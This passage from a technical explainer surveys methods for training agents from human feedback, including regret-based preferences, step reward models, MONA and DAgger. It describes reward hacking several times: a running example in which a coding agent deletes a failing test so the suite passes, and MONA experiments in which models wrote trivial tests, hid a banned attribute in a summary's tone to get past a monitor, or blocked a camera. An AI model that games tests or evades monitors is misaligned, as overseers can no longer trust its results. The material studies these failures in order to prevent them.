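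$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(\text{end})\Big).$$

| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal | 10 to 7 | 3 to 3 |
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 |
| Best return from the start | −10 | −3 |
| Best return from the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −3 − (−3 − 3) = 3 |

If the choice formula uses regret, with lower regret better, the probability of preferring the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. Someone who looked only at where the agent ended up would choose the second clip, which finishes closer to the goal. Regret measures the quality of the agent's decisions, so the second clip gains no advantage from its lucky starting point.

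Knox and colleagues tested this on people using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of each move. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. The regret model fits better, but still not very well. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and no model can get below 0.69 on those answers.

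With a few dozen preferences or fewer, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The summed-reward model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

A mathematical problem with summed reward explains part of this weakness. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. But each step now earns +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't rule this out when the agent's behaviour determines how long a task lasts. Christiano and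 colleagues avoided the problem by making all their tasks a fixed length, which they did because they worried that the end of an episode would give away information about the goal. If preferences are predicted from regret instead, adding 2 does change the predictions, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would then be enough to recover the best policies.

For complete runs, the choice between the two models matters much less. If two runs start from the same situation, both reach an end, and nothing depends on chance, the difference in regret equals the difference in summed reward. Runs A and B meet the first two conditions, so a team that compares complete runs on one task avoids most of the disagreement between the models. The models can still disagree when chance affects the result. If an agent guesses a date format without checking and happens to be right, its total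 reward is as high as if it had checked, but its regret is higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on how we ask them, so the instructions to reviewers should specify which to judge.

Judging regret also requires the reviewer to know what good behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues expect people with less expertise to be less likely to know this. A customer who can see that an invoice is wrong may not know what the agent should have done about it.

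### Training the policy without a reward model

If preferences reflect regret, a reward model fitted to them on the usual assumption learns the *optimal advantage*, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available, instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the optimal advantage is used as a reward. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) show that this leaves the best policy unchanged. But someone who knows how good each action is already knows how to act, so they asked whether the reward model and the reinforcement learning were necessary.

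Their method uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a small bonus, with weight α, for keeping its behaviour varied. The best policy $\pi^*$ under this bonus satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

so the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms gives the chance that a person prefers clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$:

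$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\exp\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The only unknown is the policy, so the usual Bradley-Terry loss can train it directly. For example, suppose two clips have three steps each, and α and γ are both 1. If the policy gives each action in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5 and each action in the other clip 0.2, the sums of the log-probabilities are −2.08 and −4.83. The predicted preference is then 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. Training lowers the loss further by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the others. Adding a constant is no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation must add up to 1.

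Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on pairs of answers without a reward model, is a special case of their method in which the compared clips are one step long and start from the same situation.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main alternative learned a reward and then ran reinforcement learning on the same data. With numerical descriptions of the scene and 10,000 comparisons, the new method beat this alternative on five of the six tasks. With images, the two performed about equally, but when the researchers labelled every possible pair of clips, the new method won four tasks and tied one. It also trained 1.6 times as fast, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

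A simulated expert labelled the comparisons by regret, exactly as the method assumes, so these results don't show how well it handles human preferences. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated walking robots, and the researchers first trained a model to predict more. The method beat both alternatives on one dataset (109 against 87 and 89) but did worse than both on another (48 against 72 and 77). The person who labelled the second dataset had apparently followed rules planned in advance, so their choices may not have reflected regret.

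With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that tend to choose actions that appear in none of the comparisons. Hejna and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Language-model agents are now trained in a similar way on complete runs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of multi-turn runs but warns that this gives only coarse supervision. This is because, without discounting, the loss in the formula above gives every action in a run the same weight, much as GRPO does. A preference for run B over run A therefore discourages A's harmless steps as strongly as it discourages the deletion.

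Using one judgement for every step can also change how much each run counts. Many systems store each turn as a separate training example because the full history would be too long. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) points out that a run's influence then depends on its number of turns and tokens. If every example has equal weight, run B counts 20 times and run A 12 times, although nobody decided that B was more important. The paper instead sets each run's weight explicitly. This balances the runs but does not determine which steps within a run deserve credit.

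### Comparisons that come with a reason

Even if people's choices perfectly reflected what they cared about, a comparison wouldn't show why one run was better. Run B leaves the test alone, but it is also longer. A reward model that gives every step 0.1875, whatever the agent does, gives B a total of 3.75 and A a total of 2.25. The gap of 1.5 and the loss of 0.20 are the same as in the earlier example. If the careful runs in the training data are usually the longer ones, the model may learn to reward length instead.

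In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to give a short reason for their choice, such as "because it avoids collisions". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to separate the feature that mattered to the choice from features that happened to accompany it.

The method represents a run as a list of numbers, a vector $\phi$. A language model that doesn't change during training turns the task description into another vector $\theta$, and the reward is the product $\phi^{\top}\theta$. The same language model turns the reason into a third vector $\psi$, which defines a direction. ReCouPLe then splits the run's vector into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

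$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

The reward splits into the same two parts. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the part along the reason, so the model has to fit the choice using that part alone. A second loss penalises differences between the two runs in the other part. A third loss limits the share of the reward that comes from the reason, because otherwise the other part could shrink to nothing.

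For example, suppose the reason points along the first of two axes and the task vector is (0.8, 0.6). If the model represents the preferred run as (3, 1) and the rejected run as (1, 1), their rewards differ by 1.6, all of it along the reason. The Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.18 and the second loss is zero. If the model instead represents the preferred run as (1, 3), that run's reward is still higher by 1.2, but all of the difference lies outside the reason. The Bradley-Terry loss rises to 0.69, no better than guessing, and the second loss is 1.2², or 1.44. Training therefore moves the model towards the first representation.

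The main experiment used a simulated robot arm and two cubes, and the robot had to handle the larger one. In the training data for picking up and pulling, the larger cube was always red, and for placing and pushing it was always blue. A program provided 1,000 comparisons per task, always with the reason that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still preferred the correct run. Guessing would score 50%. The averages are:

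| Method | Numerical data, two tasks | Numerical data, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| Reason as an additional score | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |

The strict version requires the two runs to be equal in everything but the reason, while the looser one only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than anything else. The strict version did best or tied for best in every setting, but with numerical data and four tasks it gained only two points over comparisons alone. Neither colour consistently marked the larger cube across the four tasks, so the variety of tasks had already weakened the link between colour and size. The reasons helped much more with images, where colour is easy to see.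 For picking up a cube in the two-task image setting, the model trained on comparisons alone chose correctly only 17% of the time, because it had learned to rely on colour, which indicated the wrong cube.

Better reward models also led to better policies after the swap, especially for picking up and pulling. Not every comparison needed a reason. In the numerical picking task, the strict version scored 82% with reasons for all comparisons and 78% with reasons for a quarter of them, while a model trained on that task without reasons scored 54%. Phrasing the reasons in 16 different ways raised the score to 87%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on exact wording.

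The strict version is less suitable when reasons differ from one pair to the next. In another experiment, preferred and rejected runs had different background colours, and the program drew its reasons from several possibilities, such as a firm grip. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the looser version chose correctly 79% of the time in one pushing task and 90% in the other, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict version. Training on both tasks without reasons gave 37% and 23%. Reasons also helped a little with an unfamiliar task. Models trained with reasons on three tasks judged a fourth correctly 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 55% without reasons.

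These reasons came from a program that had access to the true reward, so they were nearly always relevant and never dishonest. People are less reliable. If a reviewer prefers run B because it kept the test that the other run deleted, but writes that B's code is tidier, the strict version will train the reward model to ignore the deletion. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain, and they haven't tested the method with people or on physical robots. Until someone does, it seems safer to collect reasons for a sample of comparisons and check them against what happened in the runs before training on them.

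## Assigning credit to individual steps

When people only say which of two complete runs they prefer, the training algorithm has to infer which steps made the difference. People can often point to those steps, either by reacting while the agent acts or by marking a recording afterwards. Turning their reactions into a reward is difficult, mainly because people don't give praise and blame the way a reward function assigns reward.

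### Praise and blame while the agent acts

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. They assume that an attentive person has already considered where an action will lead, so each press is a verdict on what the agent has just done. The agent fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's signal for action $a$ in situation $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

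$$a=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a'}\hat H(s,a').$$

The agent never adds up future praise, so training it is ordinary supervised learning. The model doesn't change when the person gives no feedback, because they may have stopped paying attention. The agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for trying new actions. After enough disapproval of a bad action, its predicted score falls below that of another action, and the agent switches.

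People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast agent may already be on a later step by then. TAMER therefore spreads each press over several recent steps, in proportion to the chance that the person was responding to each one. In Mountain Car, a simulated driving task, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that reactions took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

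Nine people used live feedback to train agents to play Tetris, where each placement of a piece counted as one action and the delay in feedback didn't matter. After the trainers had made two practice attempts, their agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by the third game. The other methods had cleared five lines or fewer by then, although some of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a conventional learning algorithm for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of the algorithm caught up. The four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

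### Why praise does not add up

Treating the key presses as rewards and maximising their sum with a standard algorithm fails, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) shows. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more praise than blame. If praise outweighs blame, the agent can probably find a loop of behaviour that earns a little praise on every pass. Reaching the goal ends the task and stops the praise, so an agent that maximises the total avoids the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

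Suppose a reviewer gives a coding agent +1 for every sensible step, including each time it reads a relevant file. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step run that fixes the bug has a discounted return of about 18, while rereading the same two files forever has a return of 100. The reviewer would have to add 99 points to the last step of the successful run to make the two equal.

To test this, Knox and Stone took models of 19 people's feedback in Mountain Car and trained new agents on each model's predictions with different discount factors. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet for every model, the undiscounted agent collected more predicted praise than an agent that maximized only the next signal. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were going in circles. The people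 had originally trained agents that maximized only immediate feedback, and may have adapted their feedback to that. But whenever net praise continues until the task ends, an undiscounted agent can collect more of it by not finishing.

In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found that tasks with no final state reduce the problem, since reaching the goal no longer cuts off the praise. But generally positive feedback still caused trouble in these tasks when the agent updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one.

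People seem to mean their feedback as comments on actions rather than as rewards for the learner to accumulate and maximise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual animal and found that the first explanation fitted their feedback better than the second.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's skill

As Jeon and colleagues noted, people may praise or blame an agent relative to what they expect of it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. Participants saw the dog behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated each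 step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same action that the others criticized. A fixed function of situation and action can't produce this pattern, though individual ratings varied a great deal and the difference between the passable and good groups was not statistically significant.

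MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates the advantage of an action. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but about −1 when it nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, though they may also get tired.

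Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), puts the feedback $f_t$ where a standard policy-gradient method would put its own estimate of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha f_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here θ are the policy's parameters and α sets the size of the update. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged. COACH doesn't need a reward model. To allow for the person's reaction time, it applies each signal to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also keeps a decaying record of recent actions, so that earlier ones get some of the credit.

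One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that required combining earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one scenario with TAMER, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later rewarded it only once for the same thing, the robot moved off. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the predicted score for staying fell below the score for moving. With COACH, any reward strengthens the action. The demonstration used a single expert trainer, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learning from raw images in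 Minecraft.

If people grade against the agent's current ability, their grades go out of date. When an agent that usually forgets to open the configuration file remembers to, a person might say "well done", but that praise is too generous once the agent always opens the file. Teams that reuse stored feedback should therefore record which version of the agent the person was watching, or ask people to grade against a fixed standard.

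### Marks on a recording

Live feedback suits an agent that a person can follow at full speed. When runs are long, or many people have to judge them, it's easier to record them and let reviewers move back and forth through the recordings. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this for agents in a simulated house. In each five-minute session, one person asked questions or set tasks in ordinary language, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub, and the agent responded through an avatar.

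Raters watched the recordings from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments when it made clear progress towards the current goal or clearly moved away from it. They made 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 sessions, or about 14 per session. The sessions included some between two people and some in which a second person took over the avatar when the agent was failing. Most sessions had only one rater.

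Abramson and colleagues had decided against comparing complete sessions because two open-ended sessions had too little in common. Their *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model* instead compares two moments in the same session. If a rater put a positive mark between time $t$ and a later time $t'$, they count as preferring the later moment, and if the mark was negative, the earlier one. A network assigns a utility $U$ to everything that has happened up to a given moment, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the later moment is

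$$\hat P(t'\succ t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t}))}}.$$

The researchers trained the model on pairs of moments with one or more marks between them, all of the same sign. They also created artificial failures by attaching the wrong instruction or reply to some sessions, so that the model had to check whether the behaviour matched the request.

The reward for a step is the change in utility:

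$$r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t}).$$

If a reviewer marks the deletion in run A as a step backwards, the model might learn a utility of 1 just before step 11 and −1 just after it. It then predicts an 88% chance that the reviewer prefers the earlier moment, and step 11 gets a reward of −2. Without discounting, the rewards in a run add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing from a loop that returns it to the utility it started with. Using marks this way avoids the positive circuits problem if the reward model scores such loops correctly.

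The researchers trained the agent by replaying a person's recorded instructions while it acted freely, and continued to train it on human behaviour at the same time. A recording can't answer a clarifying question, so the agent couldn't learn to ask one. It still did better in every evaluation than an agent trained only by imitation. On a test of putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, a little over nine-tenths of the rate for human players in the same role. It also finished tasks faster.

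Agents trained on programmed rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but badly on scenarios taken from sessions with people. The marks helped more with movement than with answering questions. In a smaller trial on building towers, the team collected marks on the improved agent, updated the reward model and trained again. After this second round, the agent scored higher than people did.

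The method depends on people recognising progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may prefer to judge what is happening at that moment, and that the method weights every mark equally. The agent may then avoid a step that usually looks like a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. In the date example, if the agent undoes its own edit, a reviewer might mark that as a step backwards, although undoing a wrong edit is often right.

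### Three sources of step labels

Step-level feedback for language models began with mathematics. A step reward model, usually called a process reward model (PRM), scores each line of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual lines and released the labels as PRM800K, which had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after filtering. Before starting, labellers had to match at least 75% of a set of reference labels.

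Most of the solutions they labelled were wrong but persuasive. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that after a first phase, which made up about 5% of the data, the team ranked several solutions to each problem with its current step reward model and sent people the highest-ranked incorrect ones. Labels on these solutions can correct the model's mistakes, whereas labels on obvious errors are mostly redundant. The same approach would suit agents. Run A passes the tests and would probably get too high a score from an untrained reward model, so it is more useful to review than a run that crashes at step 2.

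Human labels are expensive, so later researchers derived step labels from outcomes. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, lists two well-known examples. Math-Shepherd judges a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the correct answer, and OmegaPRM organises the sampling as a tree search. For an agent, this means saving the state after a step, running the policy from there to the end several times, and recording the share of runs that succeed. That share estimates $Q$, the expected return after the action.

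This is harder for an agent than for a mathematical solution. The environment has to be restored exactly each time, which is easy for a folder of code but impossible once the agent has sent an email. Small differences also take many continuations to detect. If editing the parser blind lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, it takes about 200 continuations from before the edit and 200 from after it to make the measured difference twice its standard error.

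The estimates also carry over any fault in the outcome. Step 11 of run A deletes the failing test, so every continuation from there passes and the deletion gets a perfect score. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a manual check of 450 step labels of this kind led to 46 corrections, a moderate error rate of about 10%. That task has a fairly reliable outcome, though, and an average error rate gives little information about the particular steps that a policy will learn to exploit.

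The third source is a language model that judges each step against written criteria. It needs no continuations to recognise that deleting a test is bad. *PRO-Step* (2026) used such a judge to label the steps of agents that answer questions by searching for documents, and a manual check of 50 runs agreed with the judge 84% of the time. The judge's agreement with a second, stronger model was high for final answers but close to chance for intermediate reasoning, where it had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Agreement between model judges and people needs separate consideration, because a policy can learn to get high scores from the judge for steps that people would rate poorly.

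*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that any learned step reward model brings back the vulnerability that automatic tests were meant to remove, and argues for checking steps with code wherever possible. In the date example, a few lines of code could detect that a test file has disappeared, but not whether the agent read the configuration file carefully enough.

### Step reward models for agents

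Unlike a line of mathematics, which is either valid or not, an agent's action can be reasonable and still not advance the task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the quality of an action usually has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Accordingly, in 2025 researchers working on agents shifted from judging whether a step is correct to estimating how much it helps.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) has the agent finish tasks repeatedly, uses the results as targets for a step reward model, and trains the policy on that model's scores. This requires little change to existing RLHF software. A variant learns step rewards from demonstrations alone, so it needs no outcome reward. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, 3-billion-parameter models trained in these ways outperformed agents built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o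 had no such training on the tasks, so the result is stronger evidence for practice with step rewards than for any particular way of assigning credit.

During training, the model that scores the steps can also receive information that the agent doesn't have. *SWEET-RL* (2025) does this for agents that work with a collaborator over several turns on programming and web design. In the date example, the scoring model might receive the corrected configuration file. It could detect at step 3 that the agent was editing the wrong file, without waiting for the tests. This approach raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other methods for multi-turn training, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or exceeded GPT-4o on the researchers' own benchmark. The extra information makes the scores more accurate, but someone has to supply it for every training task.

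A step reward model can become outdated as the policy changes. This happened to the reward model of Christiano and colleagues when all its comparisons came from early in training. *RLAnything* (2026) keeps training the reward model alongside the policy and adapts the tasks. The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested the agents in ALFWorld and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Each addition improved the policy, including on kinds of task not in its training data.

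Step reward models can also be useful after training. The agent can sample several runs and keep the one with the best score, or sample several next steps and continue from the one that scores best, as *AgentPRM* (2025) describes. Neither method changes the policy, so it can't learn to exploit the scores. However, picking the highest of many scores still favours runs that the reward model overrates.

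### Adding step scores to the outcome

A team with both an outcome reward and step scores has to combine them. The simplest rule adds the average score of a step to the outcome of its run. If $o$ is the outcome, and $m$ judgements of step $t$ give scores $s_{t,1},\dots,s_{t,m}$ of −1, 0 or +1, the step's reward is

$$r_t=o+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{t,j}.$$

The scores can come from people, model judges or comments attached to a step. Suppose three reviewers read run A, which passed, so its outcome is 1. An unmarked step counts as 0.

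| Step | Scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| An unmarked step | 0, 0, 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Step 3, the blind edit | −1, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 |
| Step 11, the deletion | −1, −1, −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The deletion now gets the same reward as an unmarked step in a failed run. In the earlier group of eight runs, half of which passed, the average reward per step would be about 0.5. Step 11 therefore has a negative advantage instead of the positive one it had under the plain outcome reward.

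Whether this discourages deletion depends on how often the reviewers mark it and how often an honest attempt would succeed. If they mark a share $q$ of deletions and never mark honest attempts, deleting the test earns an average reward of $1-q$. An honest attempt that succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average, so the reviewers have to mark more than half of the deletions. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed one time in eight, they have to mark more than seven-eighths. Doubling the weight of the step scores lowers this second threshold to about 44%, but it also doubles the effect of any mistaken mark.

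These calculations credit each step with only its own reward. If the algorithm instead adds the rewards of all later steps, as standard reinforcement learning does, every unmarked step in a passing run adds another 1 to the total. Run A would total about 10.3, run B would total 20, and a run that took 200 unmarked steps to pass would total 200. This is the positive circuits problem again, caused here by the outcome reward instead of praise.

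Even without the sum, the steps that made the deletion possible still get the outcome reward. If the agent found the file with the failing test in step 10, that step looks harmless, so nobody marks it and it gets the full reward of 1. Reviewers who see the deletion can correct this by marking step 10 too, but this doesn't work for a plan whose last step doesn't look wrong.

### Training only on the next step

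Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for plans that reviewers can't see through. They distinguish undesired actions that earn high reward on their own from undesired strategies that need at least two steps to pay off. Their method targets the multi-step kind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the idea is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Instead of the expected return, MONA chooses each action to maximise

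$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes that judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Suppose the test suite runs at step 12 of run A, one step after the deletion. Under MONA, the passing result counts only for step 12. The overseer judges the deletion at step 11 on its own merits, and an overseer who reads the command has no reason to think that deleting a test will fix the dates. Step 10 gets no credit for making the deletion possible.

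The researchers tested the method in three environments built so that cheating could earn reward. In the first, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program earned reward for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the program's reward didn't affect training on the test-writing step. The measured reward was lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers repeated each training run ten times.

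In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent given ordinary training never mentioned nationality in its summaries, but it described the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and learned to use the tone when deciding. Changing only the nationality made this agent's decisions much worse but didn't affect the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

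In the third environment, a small grid world, the agent was rewarded for pushing a box into a hole, and it could collect this reward twice by first blocking a camera with one box. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, the researchers found a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

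In MONA, approval has to be a prediction by a person or a model that judges whether a step seems sensible. In the loan task, the researchers tried computing approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Repeated continuations, the usual easy way to get step labels, are therefore unsuitable for MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule them out.

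MONA doesn't prevent an undesired action that is rewarded immediately. In the programming environment, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, since it receives the reward for passing at that same step. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. If a coding agent can delete a test and run the suite in a single command, the deletion is rewarded within one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. MONA also only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, so a model that had learned to cheat elsewhere might continue to cheat.

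An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition score lower on the measured reward, and some of the behaviour it fails to learn may be good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. The paper's experiments can't show how large this loss would be for a useful agent, since the two with language models had only two steps and the grid world was tiny. The loss could be substantial on tasks like debugging, where success may depend on following a hunch that looks pointless to everyone else.

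In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because training over a full run against an imperfect monitor can teach the agent to evade it. One compromise is to count rewards from the next few steps and use approval for everything later. For a coding agent, that might mean letting an edit earn credit for the compiler's response on the next step, but not for the later results of a test suite that the agent could have altered in between.

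## Learning from corrections and takeovers

If a person only marks a step as bad, the agent learns what to avoid but still has to find something better by trial and error. In a correction, the person supplies the better action by editing the agent's output, pushing the agent onto a different course, or taking control for a few steps. Demonstrations also contain good actions, but only for situations the demonstrator encountered, and an agent that makes mistakes ends up in others.

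### How small errors compound

Suppose people record many runs like run B, and a model learns to predict their next action. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. Everyone in the recordings reads the configuration file before changing any code, so no recording shows what to do after a blind edit to the date parser. When the model first makes that edit and leaves the parser half-broken, its next action will probably be bad too.

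Suppose the model makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations, and after its first mistake gets every later step wrong. It will average about 0.5 mistakes in a run of 10 steps, but about 37 in a run of 100. A model that got back on course after every mistake would average 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J$ be the expected cost of a run of $T$ steps, and let ε be the rate at which the model departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert visits. Then

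$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is the model's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 100. No run of 100 steps can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't help, because in some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task and a model learns to imitate the demonstrations. Then the model acts, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The model retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

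$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon+O(1).$$

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the situations the models reached during training. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With $u=1$ and the same figures as before, the extra cost is at most 1, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the expert would need five steps to repair a mistake, $u$ is about 5 and so is the main term. For a mistake that nobody can repair, such as emailing the wrong customer, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the main term returns to 100.

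Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a person provided the steering labels. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were nearly alike and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained only on the program's play often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position the program never got into. With DAgger, the model reached those positions during training and learned to get out of them.

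### Taking over only when necessary

DAgger requires the expert to label every situation, including many that a competent driver would never get into. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) add that an expert who gives steering labels while the model drives never feels their effect, so the labels come late and overcorrect. Takeovers reduce both problems, because the expert steers only when necessary and feels the result. An earlier method, Human-Gated DAgger, imitates the expert's actions during takeovers but ignores the steps when the model was in control.

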